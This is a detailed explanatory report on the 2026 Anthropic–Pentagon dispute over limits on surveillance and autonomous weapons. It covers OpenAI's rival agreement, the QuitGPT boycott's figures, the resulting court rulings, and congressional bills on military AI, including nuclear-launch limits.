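| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out |
| A little over an hour later | Hegseth announces the supply chain risk designation and forbids military contractors to do any business with Anthropic |
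| Within hours | OpenAI announces its own agreement with the Pentagon |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation, which Anthropic receives the next day |
| 5 March | The Pentagon tells its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he also said that the department had many other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. As an alternative to the designation, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as indispensable. Trump then announced the ban more than an hour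 before the deadline.

The designation was an odd tool for a contract dispute. Congress created the power in 2010 because it worried about attacks through foreign-made components. The statute defines the risk as one that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* notes that, as of September 2026, no other American company had received the label. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, no Chinese AI company had faced an equivalent sanction. The newsletter compared Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic to the restrictions Congress had placed on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

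In a four-page memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. Yet on the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That message makes it hard to believe that he feared sabotage.

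### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had obtained limits much like those the Pentagon had just refused Anthropic. TechYes quotes his announcement that the agreement included "human responsibility for the use of force" and prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI listed three red lines, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*. Its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system.

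The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could take the work without running into the same problem. Neither the company nor the government would release the contract, but the clauses OpenAI published suggest that it avoided the problem by accepting the phrase "all lawful purposes" and tying its limits mostly to rules the Pentagon already had to follow. Anthropic had wanted limits that would hold even where the law allowed more.

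OpenAI argued that its limits were easier to enforce than Anthropic's. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said its models would run only in the cloud, where it could operate its own safety software, including classifiers that check for forbidden uses. OpenAI staff with security clearances would also stay involved. These measures would give OpenAI some chance of noticing a violation, whereas Anthropic had a contractual promise and no way to check it. Keeping the model in the cloud also means it can't run on board a drone that has lost its radio link, though it could still choose targets for a drone that has one.

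On 2 March, after three days of criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording, almost all of it about surveillance. Altman conceded that the company had been wrong to rush out the deal.

| Subject | 28 February | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | A red line against mass domestic surveillance, resting largely on existing law | An explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance |
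| Personal data bought from commercial sellers | Not explicitly covered | Covered by the ban |
| NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies | Not explicitly excluded | Excluded unless they make a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The clause on bought data matters most for ordinary people. American agencies can buy records, such as the locations of people's phones, that they would often need a warrant to demand. A model could combine far more of these records than a person could read, and build a profile of almost anyone. The exclusion of the NSA, the main US electronic spying agency, also matters, but the government and OpenAI could end it with another agreement that the public might never see.

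The Center for AI Safety reported that sceptics still thought the wording was vague enough to permit domestic surveillance. A ban on *intentional* surveillance may not cover information about Americans that a model gathers while looking for something else. Anthropic had warned in its negotiations that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited Axios's report that the two sides had not formally signed the revised agreement as of 3 March.

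The weapons clause gives even less protection. It applies only where another rule requires human control, and the main rule, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI said it was confident that the contract, the cloud-only arrangement, its safety software and existing rules would prevent the Pentagon from using its models to power autonomous weapons. The technical measures seem to offer more protection than the contract.

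Any such clause also depends on the supplier's willingness to enforce it, because outsiders aren't party to the contract and haven't read it. If OpenAI discovered a violation, it could complain, sue or stop the service, but it would know that the government had tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor after a disagreement over wording.

### QuitGPT and its numbers

QuitGPT started in January 2026, before the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and at first it had little to do with the military. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to Immigration and Customs Enforcement's (ICE's) use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants' résumés. In mid-February the campaign's website carried the demand "Stop Funding ICE and Authoritarianism". On the site, QuitGPT also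 criticised OpenAI for putting advertisements in ChatGPT, for users' emotional dependence on it, for the environmental impact of data centres and for abandoning its charitable mission.

The Pentagon agreement gave the boycott far more publicity. Protesters gathered at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and the campaign's claimed total rose to 1.5 million and then, in the first week of March, to more than 2.5 million. Many reports treated this total as the number of people who had left ChatGPT. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*, for instance, repeated the claim that over 2.5 million users had "already left".

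The campaign itself made a weaker claim. TechRounder found that the campaign's banner counted people who had "taken action as part of the boycott", and that a note described the number as an estimate from website signatures, social media share counts and app usage data. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the total included people who had cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using the app or only shared news of the boycott. Someone who signed the pledge and posted about it twice could presumably have been counted three times, and someone who shared a post may have kept using ChatGPT.

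Much of the total also predated the Pentagon deal. In February organisers had reported just over 17,000 pledges signed on the website, a much narrower measure. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, records that the broader count was over 700,000 and then over 1.2 million by 27 February, the day OpenAI made its agreement. So nearly half of the 2.5 million had joined over other grievances, although some were surely angry about the Pentagon as well.

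By May the claimed total had passed four million, and *Raving Against the Machine*, a newsletter article, said that all of these people had cancelled subscriptions. There is no good basis for that claim, because QuitGPT can't see OpenAI's billing records.

Data on app use are better evidence because they don't come from the campaign, and they show a sharp reaction. On 28 February, US removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% and downloads fell by 13%. One-star reviews rose by 775% in a day while five-star reviews fell by half, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. Live in the Future's *2.5 Million People Boycotted ChatGPT. It Didn't Save a Single Job* reports that Claude's downloads grew by 51% in a day and that it reached first place in the US App Store for the first time. Claude also overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads, according to the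 analytics firm Appfigures.

These percentages don't measure how many people left. If few people normally delete the app, four times as many may still be a small number, and a 13% fall means that most of the usual newcomers still arrived. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time. Even if all 2.5 million had permanently stopped using it, OpenAI would have lost fewer than three in every thousand users. It could have lost a larger share of its revenue if the people who left were mostly paying subscribers, but the app data don't show whether they were.

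Rutger Bregman, the Dutch historian who promoted the boycott, pointed out that switching from ChatGPT takes about ten seconds and costs almost nothing. This made QuitGPT much easier to join than most boycotts, but users could also easily return.

People who switched to Claude were also choosing a company that worked with the military. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon nearly everything except the two excluded uses, and during the same weeks it dropped a commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI, according to the Center for AI Safety. Switching made sense as support for the two exclusions, but much less sense for someone who opposed all military use.

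### The employees' response

Employees at Google and OpenAI had meanwhile organised a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", supporting Anthropic's two limits. It gained several hundred signatures within days, most of them from Google. The signatories worried that the Pentagon would play the companies against one another by telling each that a rival was about to give in, and OpenAI's agreement showed that this worry was well founded.

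Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned in early March and said surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI kept the agreement.

Some employees of Google and OpenAI also supported Anthropic in court. They asked to file a brief in California on 9 March, the day Anthropic sued, and filed another in Washington four days later. They wrote in a personal capacity, even though their employers stood to gain commercially from Anthropic's removal. A court has to at least receive such a brief, unlike a company, which can ignore a petition. The judges in Washington still ruled against Anthropic.

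### May a supplier set limits?

The case against Anthropic starts from the fact that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but not the head of a software company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, made this argument more carefully than Hegseth did. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that it can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

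According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the company's limits. An officer facing an incoming attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. And if every supplier wrote its own rules, a commander who used five models would have to remember five sets of exceptions.

Anthropic answered that it wasn't claiming a role in military decisions. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and the company said it had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic was describing what it would sell, and the Pentagon remained free to buy elsewhere. Hegseth himself had said the Pentagon had many suppliers. "Veto" is also a strong word for a promise Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

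The weapons exception is easier to defend on these terms. Manufacturers routinely tell customers what their products can't safely do, and a company that knows how its model fails is well placed to say that the model shouldn't select human targets. The surveillance exception rests on a political judgement that the law permits too much surveillance. That decision belongs to Congress, and the government has a stronger democratic objection to a company making it. Yet more Americans would be affected without the surveillance exception than without the weapons exception.

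Further assurances matter less if the law already protects people well. The Pentagon argued that it only wanted to do what the law allows, so nobody should need them. OpenAI's amendment weakens that argument. If existing law had clearly prevented the military from using AI to monitor Americans through purchased personal data, OpenAI would have had little reason to add a clause about it.

The legal gap is even wider for autonomous weapons. No US statute forbids them, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them. Permitting "all lawful uses" therefore lets the Pentagon decide much of what it may do. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that this is normal, since Congress has always left most military rules to the department and can intervene at any time.

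A supplier's limits are a poor substitute for a law, partly because the company can abandon them when its interests change. Anthropic's supporters can accept this and still think Anthropic was right to refuse. A company that doubts the law is adequate can decline to sell something without waiting for Congress to act.

The Pentagon could have ended the contract without punishing Anthropic with the designation. Even OpenAI said that Anthropic should not have received it and that OpenAI had told the government so. Most of the lawsuit was about the designation, so a ruling for either side would not decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

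### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had used two statutes. The law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* that one letter relied on the 2010 power over defence procurement, and Anthropic challenged that letter before Judge Lin in San Francisco. The other letter relied on a 2018 law about federal supply chains, and Anthropic challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

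Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. As a result, MeriTalk reported, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their work for the Pentagon.

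Anthropic had unusually broad support. Former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, the main technology trade associations and Catholic theologians filed briefs in Washington supporting the company. Only Thayer's institute filed one supporting the government.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had largely abandoned its argument that the company might have a hidden way into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other models. Its remaining argument was about "trust". Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because they wanted to make a public example of a critic, and that they had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand. Lin also noted that, while the government was calling the company a threat, several agencies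 were discussing or using its new Mythos model for cybersecurity.

The Pentagon nevertheless kept treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to the OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026). The designation under the 2018 law was still in force.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute did not authorise the Pentagon's action.

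Katsas and Lin read the same events differently. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it more work during 2024 and 2025. In January 2026 Amodei called for safeguards on AI weapons in a long published essay, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas concludes that the refusal must have been the cause, and that the First Amendment doesn't oblige the government to keep a supplier whose terms it dislikes.

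This argument explains what set off the dispute better than it explains why the Pentagon did more than end the contract. Lin's evidence mostly concerned that extra step, including the attempt to stop contractors from doing even unrelated business with Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any need to show hostility or a bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among the supporters of a rehearing, according to Law360's *Catholic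 Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that day that it would take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's first order was also still pending in October. Congress might settle part of the question before the judges do. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions defence bill wording that would forbid designating an American company in this way merely because it declined contract terms.

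### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon signed classified-network agreements with Anthropic's competitors that spring, and by June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move away from Anthropic was nearly complete.

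The 180 days allowed in March had run out at the start of September, so the Pentagon missed its own deadline by several weeks. Claude was evidently hard to remove from systems in daily use, but this gave Anthropic no leverage beyond the short delay. The company had offered to help with the transition, and it could not switch off the models the military already held. Once several competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic's refusal could only affect which model the military used, not what it was allowed to do with it.

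### What the boycott changed

The public reaction very probably led OpenAI to amend the agreement. Within three days the company added wording that addressed the surveillance gap critics had identified, and Altman admitted the mistake. Customers' share of the influence is much harder to judge, because employees, lawyers and journalists were also attacking the agreement that weekend, and OpenAI had to worry about losing researchers as well as subscribers. QuitGPT's particular contribution was to make the anger visible in app rankings and uninstall figures, which executives and investors watch closely.

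The amendment is a contract term, so it counts as a written rule that binds the Pentagon, though only for one supplier's product. It may not have changed anything the military did, since the department, according to OpenAI, had said throughout the talks that it shared the commitment against domestic surveillance. Officials conceded nothing on weapons, where Anthropic's exception would have restricted them most directly.

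The boycott also helped Anthropic. In March the Center for AI Safety reported that Anthropic was gaining over a million new users a day. Some must have been curious about a company in the news, but it was in the news because it had refused the Pentagon. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. New customers made it easier for a company to refuse the Pentagon and survive such losses.

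That lesson had little effect on Anthropic's competitors. Google saw ChatGPT uninstalls rise and Claude reach the top of the App Store, yet two months later it accepted "any lawful purpose" terms with weaker limits than OpenAI's. The government's threat to exclude a company from defence work evidently mattered more than the risk of losing some customers.

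## Attempts to put limits on military AI into US law

A statute limiting military AI would apply to every company's model, and only Congress could repeal it, whereas a contract limit like Anthropic's disappears when the Pentagon changes supplier. Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed statutes on nuclear launch, autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and the punishment of suppliers. By early December 2026, they had enacted a statement of policy on nuclear weapons and some duties to report and plan. Several prohibitions had got as far as a draft of the annual defence bill.

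### How a limit becomes law

Any member can introduce a bill, but the chair of the relevant committee, who comes from the majority party, doesn't have to schedule a vote on it, and most bills never get past this stage. Sponsors of limits on the military therefore usually try to add their wording to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed an NDAA 65 years in a row, and President Trump signed the latest on 18 December 2025 (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). The Progressive Policy Institute's *The Good the Bad and the Ugly in the NDAA* (2025) calls it one of the few regular bills that still get through Congress, which is why members attach so much to it.

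The NDAA goes through four stages:

1. The Armed Services Committee in each chamber drafts a version and votes on amendments. The Senate committee does this behind closed doors, as NOTUS's *Republicans Block Pentagon Investment Ban Aimed at Trump Family* notes. The House committee's session in June 2026 lasted 14 hours and covered more than 900 amendments, most of which passed or failed on party lines, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026).
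2. Each chamber can then debate its version. In the House, the Rules Committee decides which amendments get a vote. In July 2026 it allowed more than 300 and blocked hundreds of others, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*.
3. Leaders of both parties from both chambers negotiate a single text, traditionally in a conference. They can drop a limit that appears in only one version, or even in both.
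4. Both chambers vote on the negotiated text, and the president signs or vetoes it.

The public can most easily apply pressure at the beginning, when a senator is deciding whether to sponsor a limit. Advocates can also lobby the negotiators to keep or remove particular sections. On 22 October 2026, for example, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. But the negotiators meet in private, so a voter who cares about a provision may never learn who removed it. This favours groups with staff in Washington over people who have only signed a petition.

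### Human control over nuclear launch

In April 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck (the only Republican among them) introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have used Congress's power over spending to prohibit federal funding for certain uses of autonomous weapons, without making those uses a crime. It never reached a vote and lapsed when that Congress ended. The idea has since appeared in three other texts, with different wording and legal force.

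| Text | Operative words | What they bind |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | No federal funds to use an autonomous weapon "not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or select its targets | Would have bound all federal spending |
| Biden–Xi statement, 16 November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Nobody legally; a political commitment by two leaders |
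| NDAA for 2025, signed in December 2024 | AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | A statute, but only a statement of policy |
| Senate committee's draft NDAA, June 2026 | No AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Would bind the Pentagon if enacted |

The sponsors of the 2023 bill wanted to turn an existing policy into law. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2021, a national AI commission created by Congress had recommended a public commitment of this kind. Britain and France made similar promises in 2022.

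Outside government, the Future of Life Institute, which had made *Slaughterbots*, campaigned for the limit. In July 2023 it released another short film, *Artificial Escalation*, in which the United States and China put AI into their nuclear command systems and end up in a war that neither wants. In June 2024 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all countries to agree that humans, "not machines or algorithms", would make any decision on nuclear use.

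President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement mattered mainly because China had been reluctant to make this commitment. Two months earlier, it had not endorsed the REAIM summit's blueprint, which included a similar one. But the Lima statement doesn't provide for inspections or define human control, and it isn't binding, so either country's next leader could abandon it. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, took no part.

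The 2026 draft is stronger than the 2025 law because it is a prohibition, but it covers less than some earlier texts. The 2023 bill would have applied to selecting targets as well as launching. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting in June 2026, but the Arms Control Association reports that the committee left it out. The 2022 policy also covered the information that reaches the president. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and the president had a few minutes to respond, a launch would still comply with the committee's wording because a human had made the decision.

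Few people defend letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, but in 2019 the defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States should consider an automated system that could retaliate if its leaders were dead or cut off. Faster missiles, they said, might leave a president too little time to respond. An enemy who knew about the system would also have less reason to attempt a surprise attack. The usual reply is that warning systems make mistakes. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged correctly that an alert showing American missiles was false, which an automated system might not have done. Lowther and McGiffin never persuaded the US military. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded its nuclear forces, said that AI would help with decisions but must never make them.

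### The Senate bills of 2026

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon set off a series of bills on military AI. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2026) explicitly links the two senators' bill to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist companies that insisted on safeguards. Almost all the sponsors of these bills were Democrats, who were in the minority in both chambers.

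| Bill | Sponsors | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (March) | Elissa Slotkin | Bans AI nuclear launch, AI surveillance of people in the US, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (2 June) | Kirsten Gillibrand | Senior approval and audits for high-consequence uses; ban on AI in nuclear targeting |
| HALO Act (8 June) | Adam Schiff | A named commander accountable for each attack or type of attack; tests with civilians realistically present |
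| RAIDA Act (8 June) | Chris Coons and Jack Reed | Human ability to monitor and switch off weapons; testing; no AI nuclear decisions or mass domestic surveillance |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Mark Kelly, with Rep. Suhas Subramanyam | Design and training that let operators understand and control weapons; records of targeting decisions |
| WARP Act | Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, a Republican | Study of how AI affects soldiers' skills and readiness |

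Slotkin's bill is the closest to Anthropic's two exceptions, but unlike them it allows a waiver. The defence secretary could waive the rule on lethal force in "extraordinary circumstances" if the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained people doing the same job. The nuclear ban had no waiver. González, a critic of the bill, told Responsible Statecraft that "appropriate" judgment would probably be meaningless if left undefined. The defence analyst Michael Klare thought the bill's exceptions were strict, but conceded that the Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress" if it is determined to.

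The results of the error-rate test would depend heavily on how the Pentagon ran it. In early trials, the Maven targeting system identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The test wouldn't have applied to Maven, which is a decision-support system, but a weapon with similar software could pass in the desert and fail in snow.

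None of the bills would limit how quickly the military uses AI to choose targets. In a sworn statement in June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven work used to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Officers approving targets at that pace may have very little time to look at each one. Most of the sponsors rely on human judgment as the main safeguard, but, as Just Security points out, they don't specify how much time or information a person needs to exercise it.

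### The vote on retaliation against suppliers

The first vote came in the House Financial Services Committee on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed Anthropic's designation. The committee was already revising the Defense Production Act, which it oversees and which Hegseth had threatened to use against the company. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, proposed an amendment that would "prohibit agencies from retaliating against vendors and developers of high-risk technologies" (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Silicon Valley Legislator Previews Congressional Action in Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute*, 2026). It would have protected companies that refused to let an agency use their products in ways that could harm Americans, but it would not have restricted how the military used AI.

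The committee rejected the amendment by 25 votes to 16. Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) reports that members voted along party lines. The Republican Warren Davidson called the amendment "out of place" in a law that both parties normally support, and said Congress hadn't yet worked out what to do about AI. The chairman, French Hill, warned against "undercutting all government authority" and said that defence work would always involve uses that some supplier disliked, which didn't make the government's response punitive.

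Hill's point is a good defence of ending a contract, but Liccardo's amendment was about blacklisting, which goes much further. Some Republicans were also uneasy about blacklisting. Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told NOTUS (*Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down*) that he wanted Anthropic and every other American AI company "in our toolbox" for the race with China. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Google, Nvidia and Amazon, also objected to the Pentagon's plan to blacklist a company over a contract dispute. The same idea later appeared in proposed defence bill wording against such designations.

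### What the defence bill would do

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished amending its draft on 10 June. Its Republican majority accepted AI language that mostly followed the Coons–Reed bill and included large parts of Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association. Majorities rarely put so much of the minority's work into the base text of such a bill. Reed's position may have helped, since he is the committee's senior Democrat and negotiates the NDAA with its chairman every year.

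Section 1647 of the Senate draft covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Commanders or operators would need to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" a system's use of force, and to understand the setting it operates in. The Pentagon would sort systems into two tiers of risk and decide how much human judgment each tier requires. It would also have to record failures and near misses, and train operators to question and override AI outputs.

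The draft repeats all three of Slotkin's prohibitions but leaves out her waiver, so as written it is stricter than her bill. Its surveillance clause is less specific than those in the other Democratic bills. The draft wouldn't require a person to approve each attack, because someone who supervises a swarm and can call it off would meet the standard. It would assign much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds.

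The House version has weaker limits. One section, proposed by the Democrat Sara Jacobs, would set up a programme for reporting AI failures and vulnerabilities. Another, also hers, would make the Pentagon update Directive 3000.09 and extend it to software "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. This would bring decision-support systems under the directive for the first time, although the Pentagon would write the rules. The House Armed Services Committee's summary, *FY27 NDAA*, promises faster development of autonomous systems and mentions no limits on AI.

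The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The vote is weak evidence of opinion on AI, because members were voting on a $1.15 trillion bill and divided largely by party. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the House bill and the Senate version that the committee had reported in June. The negotiated text includes autonomy requirements for crewless ships and standards for autonomous defences against small drones (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). A limit from either earlier version can become law only if the negotiators kept it, both chambers pass the text and Trump signs it.

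Even the milder provisions can be useful. The previous year's NDAA requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, and for how long, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Such reports give members a chance to object before the next year's bill, though they don't stop a weapon. The Institute for Law & AI counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the FY2026 NDAA, many of them meant to speed up adoption. Others created a committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI and required a standard way of assessing the models the Pentagon uses.

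### Objections and the sponsors' replies

The Pentagon mainly argues that proposals like these are unnecessary, because it already has a directive on autonomous weapons and says it has no wish to spy on Americans illegally. If so, a statute would mostly add paperwork and invite lawsuits over wording that commanders already understand.

But the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, and on 5 June Trump ordered it to. Five days later the Senate committee finished a draft that would make the existing review process a legal requirement, which the Pentagon could add to but no longer abolish. The sponsors' reply is weaker where their bills copy the directive's vague language, because a legal duty to use "appropriate" judgment achieves little if the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

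Opponents also worry that a statute will soon be out of date. A definition of AI that Congress writes this year might miss next year's systems, or forbid something that has become safe. Davidson's remark that Congress hadn't worked out its view on AI was a version of this objection. The sponsors have tried to address it by writing duties, such as realistic testing and a way to switch a weapon off, instead of technical specifications. Slotkin's comparison with human error would adjust as the technology improved. Congress also passes an NDAA every year, so it can regularly correct mistakes, though members may be reluctant to reopen a safeguard they fear losing.

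The objection about rivals is harder to answer, because an American statute would not bind China or Russia. In their one-page summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2026), Coons and Reed accept that the United States could lose a "decisive military advantage" by falling behind. They answer that speed "must be matched with care", and their bill orders the Pentagon to use as much AI as it can. Coons adds that threatening companies makes them less willing to work with the government, which helps China. Reed wants the United States to pass the law and then seek international rules that other countries would adopt.

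Testing probably does little to weaken an army in the long run, because a weapon that fails in realistic conditions isn't much of an advantage. Requiring human control is a bigger military problem. An operator needs a communications link to supervise a drone or call it off, and one of the main military reasons for autonomy is that enemies jam those links. A strict reading of section 1647 could therefore rule out some of the drones the Pentagon most wants, while a loose reading would allow an operator to set limits before launch and then lose contact. Unless Congress defined the terms more closely, the Pentagon's lawyers would choose between these readings.

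### Why the nuclear limit went further

Congress put a limit on the use of AI in nuclear weapons into law in 2024, when it had hardly discussed limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance. China's leader has also made a statement supporting the nuclear limit, but has made none supporting the other two.

Keeping the request narrow helped. A ban on AI making launch decisions leaves the Pentagon free to use AI for nuclear maintenance, planning and early warning, and when Gillibrand tried to extend the ban to targeting, the committee didn't agree. But being narrow wasn't enough for Liccardo's amendment, which dealt with a single practice and took no technology away from the military, and still lost by nine votes.

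Whether the military already agreed with a proposal explains more. The Pentagon had promised human control over nuclear decisions before Markey and Lieu wrote their bill, and no branch of the armed forces was planning to give it up. The same explanation fits the 2026 draft, in which the best-developed rules on autonomous weapons are those closest to the Pentagon's own directive. Liccardo, by contrast, was asking Republicans to condemn something the defence secretary had done the day before. Military agreement also limits what campaigners gain, because a law that requires what officials already intend to do changes very little until their intentions change. Such a law is valuable as protection against that change, and the rewriting of Directive 3000.09 shows why someone might want it.

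Public pressure is the weakest explanation for the nuclear limit's progress. The Future of Life Institute's film had an audience, but there was no nuclear equivalent of QuitGPT, and the official commitments of 2022 came before both the bill and the film. The street protests of 2026 were about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and limits on those have advanced less. Liccardo's vote took place in the same week that QuitGPT's claimed total passed 2.5 million, and there is no sign that the campaign swayed any Republican on the committee.

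The controversy over Anthropic probably explains why so many senators introduced bills within four months. Slotkin's bans on surveillance and on lethal force without human judgment resemble the two exceptions that Anthropic had refused to give up, and Coons and Reed both mentioned the dispute. The public's influence is hard to separate from the company's, since senators would have noticed the Pentagon blacklisting a major American firm even if nobody had deleted an app in protest.

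## The Warning Shots podcast

Few voters follow the drafting of a defence bill, so anyone who wants them to press Congress about military AI first has to get their attention. The AI Risk Network tries to do this with *Warning Shots*, a weekly podcast, also on YouTube, in which three hosts spend about half an hour discussing the week's AI news and what it means for human control. The fifteenth episode came out on 26 October 2025, so the first came out in about July. *Co-Host, Unsafe Mode*, the network's advertisement for a presenter, gives 16 July as the date of the network's YouTube launch.

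### Hosts, money and audience

John Sherman, who runs the network, is a former investigative journalist with a Peabody Award. After reading in 2023 about the risk of human extinction from AI, he became alarmed and started a podcast called *For Humanity*. Liron Shapira hosts *Doom Debates*, an interview and debate show, and Michael Zafiris makes videos under the name Lethal Intelligence. In April 2026 Shapira told listeners that he was one of six grant recommenders for the main track of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety work, and that he had influence over about $3 million.

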